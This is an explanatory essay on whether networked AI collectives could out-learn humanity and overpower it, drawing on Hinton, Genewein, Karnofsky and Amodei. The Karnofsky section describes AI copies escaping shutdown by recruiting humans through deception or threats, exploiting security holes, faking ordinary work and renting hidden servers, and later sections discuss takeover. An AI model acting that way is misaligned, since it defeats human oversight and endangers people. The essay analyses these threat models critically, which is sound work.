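# Would a networked collective of AI systems know more, and have better technology, than the humans it meets?

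## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

A networked collective of AI systems is a large number of running copies of AI models that can pass knowledge to one another. People pass on knowledge slowly. A surgeon has to put what she knows into words and demonstrations, and a student needs years to turn those into skill. An operator, however, can copy a trained model exactly, with everything it has learned, as many times as the hardware allows. Some writers infer from this difference that AI collectives would have more power than humans. The strongest form of their argument is that linked AI systems share whatever any one of them learns, so they come to know more than any group of humans can, use that knowledge to build better technology, and would therefore prevail if it came to a conflict.

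Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind of how AI might develop past human level, state the first part of this about as strongly as anyone. They describe possible "super-collectives" of very many similar AI systems that share knowledge continuously over large distances. They think it plausible that the culture of such systems would eventually develop much faster than human culture, which has to squeeze through narrow channels and loses detail on the way. That is a claim about learning, though, and several more steps lie between it and victory in a conflict. The whole inference depends on five conditions:

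1. Sharing: the systems can pass knowledge to one another.
2. Gain from pooling: together they have more knowledge than the members had apart.
3. Conversion: the knowledge becomes working technology.
4. Exclusion: humans cannot obtain it.
5. A decisive gap: the lead is large enough, and lasts long enough, to settle the outcome.

If any one of the five conditions fails, so does the inference, though its conclusion could still be true for some other reason. *Superintelligence 5*, one of a series of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three ways a mind might far exceed ours: by running faster, by consisting of many minds that work together, or by doing things that people cannot do at any speed. The five conditions bear only on the case for networks, and a single very fast system could outstrip humanity without one.

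They also leave out motive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a loss of control requires a system to have both the ability to undermine human control and a "propensity to use" that ability against human intentions. The propensity could come from training that went wrong or from somebody's instructions. Evidence that a system has an advantage is not evidence that it wants to use that advantage, or vice versa.

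### Models, copies and three ways to share

A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of many connected nodes. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using examples, so the weights store what the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues use the terms this way, and they call a model open-weight if its weights are publicly available to download.

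An instance is one running copy of a model. A popular model runs as many instances at once, all with the same weights and each serving a different user. An agent is an instance that acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents.

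An AI system usually does not learn from its conversations. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats weights as changing while developers build a model and normally staying fixed once it is in use. The exception is continual learning, in which experience keeps changing the weights after release. Without continual learning, an instance that works out something new leaves no record of it in its own weights or any other instance's. Other instances can then get what it learned only by some other route or through the next round of training.

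The most direct route is through the weights. Developers can train a model on what some of its instances have experienced and copy the new weights to all of them, so that every instance learns from experiences it didn't have. Instances with identical weights can also each calculate changes to the weights from their own experience (gradient updates), and then all apply the average. Genewein and colleagues list this among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton bases his argument about digital minds on it.

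A second route is stored notes, which one instance writes to a file or database and others look up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the example of Voyager, an agent with a skill library that operates in the video game Minecraft. Under the classification in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, such a database is part of the AI system but not the model. An instance therefore has to find and read the right note at the right moment to know what it contains.

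Instances can also send each other messages while they work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, a common standard for these messages. Messages and notes are usually in ordinary language or code, which makes them slower than a transfer of weights but lets quite different models, and people, use them. Nobody can read a set of weights the way they read a page of notes, so how a collective shares knowledge affects how easily humans could access it.

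The sharing condition would be false if the AI systems didn't read each other's outputs. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of collective intelligence in societies of AI agents, observes that such agents are equivalent to separate ones, however capable each is. Ownership is another obstacle, since rival companies have little reason to merge what their models have learned. Some lessons may also fail to transfer. Genewein and colleagues qualify their own list by noting that a record of what somebody else saw and did can be insufficient for learning to make decisions.

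### Whether the whole knows more than its parts

Many minds can do more work without knowing anything more. AI Impacts placeholder

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives everyday examples of groups doing more than one person can. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its staff, and a team of friends on trivia night may answer more questions than any of them could alone. The therapists add labour, while the hospital and the trivia team pool different knowledge.

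*Superminds Test* puts the distinction into a formula. Let $f_i(x)$ be the output of agent $i$ when it works alone on task $x$, and let $g$ be the output of the group, given some structure of interaction $\mathcal{I}$. The group has collective intelligence when

$$g(f_1, \ldots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x),$$

that is, when it does better than its best member. The trivia team can pass this test. The therapists do not, for any single patient, if each of them works alone.

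Instances of one model look more like the therapists, at least at first, because they have the same weights and differ only in what each has read and done since it started. Genewein and colleagues call it an open research question how far a collective of near-identical language models can gain from working together, and note that efficiency gains in today's AI collectives often come from parallel work rather than specialisation. Communication also takes time and effort. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which ten people would do only a bit faster than one. So the gain from pooling disappears if the members all know the same things, or if what they learn from each other isn't worth the time and effort of communicating.

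### From knowledge to technology

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. His objection applies to the conversion of knowledge into technology. Even with a better theory of materials, somebody has to run the experiments and build the factory before there is a better material. Genewein and colleagues concede that software researchers, however fast, still have to wait for the results of physical experiments, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing at will.

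Software is the exception, because the written solution is already most of the technology. The same study cites a 500,000-line program that was translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. We should therefore expect a collective's knowledge to become technology soonest in computing, and much later in fields where the work needs laboratories, materials or permission. The condition would be false for any field in which those needs, rather than knowledge, determine how fast technology advances.

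### A lead that humans cannot close

Exclusion is unusual for technology. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies typically spread. A small group with an invention usually sells or leases it, because an invention is worth more the more widely people use it. War can change that incentive, but even then he expects coalitions to share technology until only a handful of factions remain. An AI collective could not keep its knowledge exclusive if people could read its notes, question its systems, or download or steal the weights. Exclusion would hold if the knowledge stayed in a form that people could not use, or if the collective acted on it before anyone caught up.

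A lead would have to be very large to be decisive in Bostrom's sense. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. A collective might win a battle, or do terrible damage, and still not have this advantage.

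Capability alone is not enough either. KatjaGrace describes a case in which all the instances of an AI program together far exceed the rest of humanity but have no such advantage, because different parties control them and they do not act as a unit. Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he finds conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that a project need not match the whole economy if it can overpower the world's armies, or steal. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, though he agreed that a very fast and unexpected change could be decisive. His billion-dollar budget is now out of date. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same size, so his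 argument now depends more on diffusion than on this arithmetic.

### Which humans?

Bostrom's other term, collective superintelligence, means a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. By "current" he means the early twenty-first century, and he grants that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* counts corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence, but notes that Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more powerful than current human groups.

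A fixed threshold is convenient for a definition but hard to use in a forecast, because the humans a collective meets will keep advancing too. Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They chose 2010 because better tools, including AI, keep raising what people can do. A system could therefore pass their test and still not be ahead of people who have the tools of its own time.

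The opponent might be a single group cut off from what others know (as in the analogy with Tasmania), all of humanity, or humanity with AI systems of its own. Humanity is itself a network. *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, lists connected people as a possible route to superintelligence, and includes better communication and better-aligned incentives among the things that make them more capable. *Decisive strategic advantage* gives an example of why the opponent matters. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient against today's world.

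Humans with their own AI systems would not necessarily match the collective. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post cites a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program, Rybka, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to Stockfish 5, then the best program. Rybka was rated about 3050 and Stockfish 3290. One match in a narrow game is weak evidence about conflicts between societies, but it suggests that a human with a weaker machine may do little better than the machine alone. Much then depends on how far the AI systems that people can use lag behind those in the collective.

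## Copies that learn together: Hinton's argument about shared weights

People can leave notes and send messages as AI systems do, but they have no equivalent of shared weights. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this difference may make digital minds better than ours. He told the comedian Jon Stewart, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, that he came to this view early that year. Chatbots had impressed him, and he was trying to make neural networks run on analog hardware. He concluded that networks on digital computers are "just a better form of computation than us", because they can share better.

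### Mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts two ways to build a machine that learns. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture so that they all carry out the same instructions in the same way. This lets a model run on any of them. Hinton calls the model immortal because its stored weights can be loaded onto another machine if one is destroyed. An analog machine could use far less power by exploiting the peculiarities of its own components, but what it learned would depend on those peculiarities, so its connection strengths would be of little use in a different machine. The knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, so he calls this kind of computation mortal.

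Brains are mortal in this sense. They run on about 20 watts, while training a large language model takes megawatts. But a mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by letting a younger one imitate its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports an example Hinton gave at a conference in May 2023. Hinton said that if he learns a lot about quantum mechanics, teaching it to someone else is a long and painful process, but with copies of a model, "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it".

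A pseudonymous forum writer thinks Hinton overstates how hard it would be to copy knowledge out of mortal hardware (the gears to ascension, 2023, *Hinton*). An engineer might scan an analog chip while it is off, use a trained converter to fit the scan to a second chip, and then train the second chip to imitate the first. The copy would be inexact but perhaps good enough. This seems right, and it makes mortality a matter of degree. But it doesn't help people, since nobody can scan a living brain in the necessary detail.

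### How the averaging works

Training begins with the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on some examples. Suppose a network gives a picture of a bird a 55% chance of being a bird. In an interview with the political scientist Mounk, Hinton explains that training slightly changes the weight of every connection to raise that figure to, say, 55.001%, rather than to 100%. The gradient describes this change with one number per weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates all these numbers at once by passing the error backwards through the network.

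Now suppose there are $n$ copies with identical weights $w$, and each receives different data. One round of shared learning has four steps:

1. Copy $i$ runs its own examples through the network and measures its loss $L_i(w)$.
2. It calculates its gradient, $g_i = \nabla L_i(w)$.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and take the average.
4. Every copy applies the same change,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i,$$

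where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step.

For example, three copies might have a weight of 0.500, a learning rate of 0.01, and gradients for that weight of 2, 1 and −0.6. The average gradient is 0.8, so all three copies set the weight to 0.492. Each copy's weight now reflects examples it never processed. The copies are also identical again, so they can repeat the procedure.

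Stewart asked why copies of the same model would come up with different changes. Hinton answered that they wouldn't if they were looking at the same data. The benefit comes entirely from processing different data. If a thousand copies all read the same page, they would all calculate the same gradient, and the average would be no better than one copy's gradient.

The arithmetic has a further consequence. If every copy handles the same number of examples, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient of the average loss:

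$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L_i(w) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(w)\right).$$

A thousand copies that average their weights after every step therefore learn what one model would learn from a batch of examples a thousand times as large. Mathematically, Hinton's collective is a single learner that processes data a thousand times as fast. Its copies don't differ in opinion, and none has specialist knowledge that the others lack. The collective does pool knowledge, since the final weights depend on everything that any copy processed, but we shouldn't also credit it with the benefits of having many different minds.

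### Why the copies have to match

Hinton sometimes describes the copies as averaging their weight changes and sometimes, as in the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, as averaging the weights themselves. The two descriptions agree if the copies start out identical and each takes one plain step by itself:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w-\eta g_i) = w-\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i.$$

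The copies must start from the same weights $w$. In one bird-recognising network, the first of two neurons might respond to beaks and the second to feet. Another network might have learned the same two features in the opposite order. Both give correct answers, but averaging their weights position by position makes each neuron half a beak detector and half a foot detector, and the resulting network may recognise neither feature. Gradients have the same limitation, because a gradient specifies how to improve one particular set of weights and is close to arbitrary when applied to a different set.

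Two companies with separately trained models can't simply merge their models' knowledge, but they can train one model to imitate the other's outputs. This is the slow method Hinton attributes to mortal machines, although a computer can do it much faster than a human teacher.

OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean opinion piece, challenges Hinton's claim that the copies do "exactly" the same thing. Different chips and software versions round numbers differently, so large parallel calculations often give slightly different results, and communication delays make perfect synchrony impossible. This is a fair description of the hardware, but averaging doesn't need that much precision. If all the copies load the same updated weights at regular intervals, small discrepancies don't have time to accumulate, and experiments show that copies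 can drift quite far before averaging stops working.

### A trillion bits

The comparison that Hinton likes best is one of bandwidth. In a podcast excerpt published as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes. A sentence carries far less. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English contains about one bit of information per letter, which makes a few hundred bits for a long sentence. The ratio is several billion to one. (The Bristol abstract claims only that digital copies are "millions of times" more efficient at sharing, and gives no calculation.)

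But the number of bits the copies exchange overstates how much knowledge they share. Hinton told Mounk that training squeezes "trillions of bits of knowledge into only a trillion connections". If every bit exchanged were a bit of knowledge, the copies would have transferred everything the finished model knows within a handful of exchanges. Training a large model takes many thousands of exchanges, so most of the traffic must consist of small corrections that repeat or partly cancel earlier ones. A sentence of a few hundred bits can also convey a lot to a listener who already knows most of the subject, as when a plumber is told "The leak is in the second valve".

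Experiments show that copies of a model can learn together with much less communication than ordinary training uses. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng, Rusu and colleagues (2023) had eight groups of processors each train a copy of a language model on its own share of the text. After about 500 steps without contact, the groups averaged the changes in their weights and used the result to update a common model, from which they all started again. The method matched the results of ordinary training, in which processors average their updates after every step, with 500 times less communication. It also worked when the groups had different kinds of text. The models were small even for 2023, with at most 400 million weights.

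Later work made the method more practical. Douillard and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, sent the weights in portions, let the processors keep training during the exchange, and used fewer bits for each number. They reached similar quality on models with billions of weights and cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold. Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that the approach compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Outside Google, the start-up Prime Intellect had already used a version of it in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-weight model, using machines on three continents.

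These results suggest that the trillion bits in Hinton's comparison are a poor measure of what the copies learn from one another, because the copies can learn as much from a small fraction of that traffic. But the results also strengthen his case, because sharing weights takes less bandwidth than his figure suggests. A collective could do it without keeping all its hardware in one building or running extraordinary cables between buildings.

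### A thousand times one person's knowledge

Hinton credits the averaging with the breadth of today's chatbots, which in his estimate have learned thousands of times more than any one person. He told Mounk that a human life lasts about two billion seconds and so contains a few billion experiences, whereas the largest models train on trillions of examples, roughly a thousand times as many. The units aren't really comparable, since a second of life is much richer than a word of text. But on these numbers, models have learned more because copies let them get through more examples, not because they extract more from each one than people do.

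Hinton does think models store knowledge more compactly than brains. The brain has about a hundred trillion connections, a hundred times as many as a large model, but comparatively little experience to store in them. He suspects that the two are solving different problems and may use different learning algorithms. If someone discovered how brains learn so much from so few examples and gave that method to models, they would have it in addition to the advantage of copies sharing what they learn.

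The comparison with one person also leaves out the rest of humanity. People wrote nearly all of the text from which chatbots learned, so a model can contain thousands of times more knowledge than any one person has and still contain little that nobody knew before. A collective would be more impressive if it learned things that were in no book. Brown reports Hinton's example of a doctor who had seen 100 million patients and would notice trends invisible to a doctor who had seen a thousand. This example is a better argument for pooling, because the trend exists only in the combined data. But epidemiologists also find such trends, by combining patients' records in one database. Weight sharing would give the collective an advantage over them mainly where the relevant experience is hard to record.

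### What more copies add

Even if averaging works perfectly, ten times as many copies don't learn ten times as fast. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues, 2018) explains why.

The gradient from one example is a noisy estimate of the direction that would help on all examples. In Hinton's bird network, a change to one connection may improve the answer for one picture and worsen it for others, so the change has to be tested on a few hundred pictures. Mounk gives the example of a bird against a purple sunset, from which a network might learn that purple means bird. Averaging over a batch removes much of this noise, but once the average points in nearly the right direction, further examples hardly improve it. The model also cannot take a much longer step, because the gradient is accurate only close to the current weights.

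McCandlish and colleagues express the trade-off as

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1.$$

Here $S$ is the number of steps that training takes to reach a given level of performance, and $E$ is the number of examples it uses. $S_{\min}$ is the smallest possible number of steps, which would require enormous batches. $E_{\min}$ is the smallest possible number of examples, which would require tiny batches and a great many steps. They define the critical batch size as $B_{\text{crit}} = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. Since the number of examples is the batch size times the number of steps, $E = BS$, the relation gives

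$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right).$$

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

If a task takes at least 10,000 steps and has a critical batch of 1,000 examples, a thousand copies that each contribute one example per step need 20,000 steps and 20 million examples. Ten thousand copies need 11,000 steps and 110 million examples, so a collective ten times as large uses 5.5 times as much experience and finishes in a little over half the time. Another tenfold increase would save only 900 more steps, and no number of copies could finish in fewer than 10,000.

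McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical size rises as a model improves during training, and it tends to be larger for harder tasks, where individual examples are a less reliable guide. Very large collectives should therefore have the greatest advantage on difficult, noisy problems where each copy contributes a little evidence. When a hundred examples are enough to learn something, most of a million copies would add almost nothing, though the spare copies can work on other subjects.

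### Lessons that overwrite each other

A single weight affects a model's behaviour on many subjects, so a change that improves the model on tax law can make it worse at chemistry. OhmyNews objects to Hinton on these grounds, arguing that training on one server's data may lower a weight that training on another's would raise.

Conflicts between copies are less serious than they sound within a single round of averaging. If one copy's gradient for a weight is 1 and another's is −1, the average is zero and the weight doesn't change, but other weights, on which the two copies conflict less, can change to accommodate both lessons. Ordinary training resolves an enormous number of such conflicts because its examples are mixed, which is how one model learns to handle both tax law and chemistry.

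A model forgets when it learns one thing after another instead of a mixture. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, trained a small network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving the number two. As it learned the new sums, it rapidly lost the old ones. Large language models have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model new facts and then tested it on a standard set of questions about other facts. When training could change all the weights, the model's score on those questions fell by 89%. With a common technique that trains only a small set of added weights, it still fell by 71%. With their own method, which changes only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, it fell by 11% for the same amount of new learning.

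This matters for a collective whose members do different jobs. A copy that spends six months on tax returns, updating its weights as it learns, would get better at tax and worse at everything else. If another copy specialised in chemistry, an average of the two might be worse at each subject than the copy that specialised in it. The copies in the DiLoCo experiments avoided this problem, although they trained on different texts, because they returned to a common model every few hundred steps. Developers can also mix old examples in with the new. Both remedies take time and computation, and both need someone to coordinate the copies. The 11% result suggests that the problem may be solvable, but a loss of that size after every batch of new facts would soon add up.

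### 2,500 years in a day

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) estimates how fast such a collective could learn. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, expected that the developer of a large language model in 2030 could run at least a million copies that learn in parallel at human speed. Together, the copies would do a million days of learning each day. That is a bit more than 2,700 years, which he rounds down to about 2,500. If a chatbot today learned from a million simultaneous users, it would gather 114 years of conversation in an hour.

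He anticipated the objection about diminishing returns. He noted that developers routinely train with batches of millions, and McCandlish and colleagues predict little loss of efficiency below the critical size. This answer is reasonable for broad training on varied text, but less clearly right for a particular skill. Suppose, for illustration, that the critical batch size for some skill is 100,000 experiences and that each of the million copies contributes one to every update. The batch would then be ten times the critical size, and the collective would need 11 times the minimum number of examples. Its 2,500 years of experience would equal about 230 years of the most example-efficient learning, which is still far more than a career.

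A harder problem is that the 2,500 years consist of single days. A medical student's second year builds on her first. A million people who each spend one day in a hospital have a lot of combined experience, but none of them has followed a patient through a year of treatment, or tried an idea, watched it fail after a month and tried another. Frequent averaging helps because each copy can start its next hour with what all the others learned in the last, but it cannot make a month-long treatment finish sooner. Steinhardt's figure is therefore most informative about skills that can be practised in short episodes with quick feedback, such as conversation or programming.

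The estimate also assumes that the copies learn from their work at all. Two essays by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel show how much depends on this assumption. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) argues that people underestimate the advantages AI workers would gain just from being digital. A company cannot duplicate its best engineer, and it loses much of what she knows when she leaves. An automated company could copy its best AI worker with all of its unwritten knowledge, send the copies to different parts of the business, and merge what they learned there.

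A few months later, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel explained why this hadn't happened. Unlike a human employee, the models he used for his own work did not get better at it over time. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions would be good enough. He gave even odds that AI systems would be able to learn on the job as well as people by 2032. If they could, he expected very rapid change even without further progress in algorithms, because copies working throughout the economy could combine everything they learned.

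Patel's two essays are consistent. He thinks shared learning would be extremely powerful, but that the systems of 2025 lacked the ability it depends on. Developers were already using Hinton's mechanism daily, but only in training, where the copies process data that they have been given. The copies did not yet use it to learn from experience they gathered themselves while working.

### Whether models learn from use

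Released models still normally keep their weights fixed, and OhmyNews bases its reply to Hinton on this, arguing that a chatbot that seems to remember its user is only looking up stored conversation. The piece adds that the AI does not update its copies on its own. Somebody has to turn conversations into usable training material, calculate the update, store the new weights and distribute them. Nothing in the mathematics requires a human to do this, but for now the companies that run the copies control how they share weights.

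Learning in training and learning from use are also less distinct than this suggests. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Cursor, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor records whether users accept the suggestions, trains the model on those reactions and releases the result, then repeats the process with data from the new version. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one took an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

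The copies that serve Cursor's users produce records, and a central computer calculates the update from them. The copies never calculate gradients themselves, but this doesn't change the result, because the average of their gradients would equal the gradient on their pooled data. Retraining on records of use is Hinton's mechanism with a delay, which can be as short as two hours.

Cursor's example is an easy case because the task is narrow and every suggestion gets immediate feedback. A general assistant that helps with a legal dispute may never receive feedback on whether its advice was good. Customers may also refuse to let a developer train on their documents, and a developer that trains on unchecked conversations risks giving every copy the same mistake.

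## A population of copies: Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Even if copies of an AI system learn nothing from one another, there can be many of them, and Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that numbers might be enough to defeat humanity. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes for people who find the idea of a war between AI and humanity comical. By defeat he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks whether AI systems all over the world would succeed if they coordinated against people, and leaves aside why they would try.

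Bostrom and others had usually based the case on superintelligence, meaning an AI that could out-plan people, hack software everywhere and invent new weapons. Karnofsky finds this plausible but unnecessary for the argument. He assumes AI systems that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and nothing more. He compares them to highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

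Two of the five conditions matter much less here. The copies don't have to share what they learn, or know more together than apart. Like the ten therapists, they might add only labour. They do have to act together, but Karnofsky says little about how they would, beyond remarking that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

### Where several hundred million copies come from

It takes far more computation to train a model than to run one copy of it, so a developer with enough hardware for the training can afterwards run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes both costs from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computation that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetical operation on a computer. He assumes $10^{30}$ FLOP for training and $10^{14}$ FLOP per second for each running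 copy:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}.$$

The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates. Karnofsky assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computation she estimated, and that training it takes ten times the computation she expected anyone to have available in 2036. He chose these figures to describe a world in which human-level AI arrives fairly early, and he notes that her central estimates would give even more copies, but later. In 2021, a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the training would have cost ten trillion dollars,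 or a tenth of that year's world economic output. The scenario therefore requires computing to become much cheaper, or a government to pay for the training.

The "year each" is also a choice, because the calculation fixes only the total amount of work. The number of copies the same machines could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took 100 days, they could run about 1.2 billion copies for 100 days.

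The same division gives a far smaller population for a real model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion weights that learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and running takes two. The computation used to train a model of any size could therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model learned from, or about 45 trillion for this one. If a copy working at human pace produces ten tokens a second, that is enough to run about 140,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure is some two thousand times larger because he assumes much more training relative to the computation needed to run the model. Ten tokens a second is a guess, and developers have since trained models for longer. Still, the fact that training takes more computation than running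 is not enough to imply hundreds of millions of copies.

Karnofsky treats his number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same machines. Either would enlarge the population, which could then earn and discover more. He thinks it might quickly reach billions.

### Turning workers into power

Copies that work remotely would have no army, and people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky answers that the copies would look for hardware that people could not easily shut down. They might recruit human allies, by payment, deception or threats, to rent servers and buy property for them. They might also exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work while they did something else. A modest site would be enough for a large population to design weapons and build robots. He expects that by then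 companies and governments would already have handed AI systems control of many vehicles, robots and drones.

Karnofsky's copies would also have difficulty turning knowledge into technology, since another hundred million researchers would not make a clinical trial run faster. And no organisation has ever had to find useful work for hundreds of millions of new staff within a year. The copies would start with research and financial trading, which they can do from a computer, and buy whatever else they need. This seems right for the first few billion dollars, but trading profits are limited, and a hundred million skilled traders would mostly compete with one another.

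Competition between countries complicates the argument further. Governments that foresaw human-level AI would spend years competing for chips, and whoever built it first might have a monopoly for only six months to two years. Governments might also use their hardware for surveillance or fleets of drones instead of AI researchers. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments with their own AI would keep one another in check. He replies that the balance between AI systems and humans is what matters if the AI systems side with each other. That is true, but he assumed from the start that they would side with each other. If each country's systems remained loyal to their owners, his several hundred million copies would be divided among rival countries. Military competition could also make his scenario easier, because governments might build fortified AI research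 sites with their own power supply, which a hostile population of copies could use as a base.

The exact number may matter less than Karnofsky's calculation suggests. He also considers a world in which people run only a few human-level systems. Most of the world's computers would then be available to any AI that escaped, and it could hack into some servers, copy itself, earn money and rent more. Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed the essay with him, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that started this small would depend much more on avoiding detection, and would gain the advantage in numbers only later.

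### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assumes more capable workers than Karnofsky does. He describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can pursue a task for weeks, and takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, which he says matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. The copies could work separately or together, with some groups trained for particular jobs. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

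To explain his worry, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such people suddenly appeared somewhere in the world, each able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. They would do as much work as 500 million people at normal speed, so his country would be about as productive as Karnofsky's population, even before counting the greater intelligence of its people.

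Extra speed is more useful than the same amount of extra labour. One worker who is ten times as fast can do the jobs of ten ordinary workers in turn, but ten ordinary workers cannot always match the fast one, because some steps depend on earlier ones, as when the tenth lemma of a proof depends on the ninth. Amodei concedes, however, that waiting for the physical world or other software to respond may slow down the AI instances he describes.

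Amodei thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he mostly discusses whether it would. He argues only briefly that it could, saying that people reasonably feared Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might dominate the world, and that this country would be much smarter. But those countries had territory, factories and armies, whereas a datacenter depends on somebody else's power station. Amodei replies that the AI could take control of existing robots such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or act through people it never meets. All of this is possible, but it would take time, and the country would be vulnerable in the meantime.

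### How fast the population could grow

Genewein and colleagues give the most careful account of why AI populations might outgrow ours. They list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence:

1. Faster input and output: current models can already read several books in seconds.
2. Faster internal processing, through quicker steps or more of them in parallel.
3. Larger working memory, and a greater capacity to memorise.
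4. Independence from particular hardware, so that a system can move to a better computer.
5. Lossless copying of both a program and its memories.
6. High-bandwidth sharing of experience, including the averaged weight changes on which Hinton relies.

All six grow with computing power, while a human brain stays much the same. The fifth matters most for Karnofsky's argument because a developer can start as many copies of a specialist as the work requires, stop them when it runs out, and restart them later with their memories intact.

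They estimate growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently software uses it. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment rises about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. If a developer could at first run only 1,000 instances of a human-level model, tenfold annual growth would allow it to run 100 million after five years, or a million that were each a hundred times as fast. This could happen even if the models themselves stopped improving.

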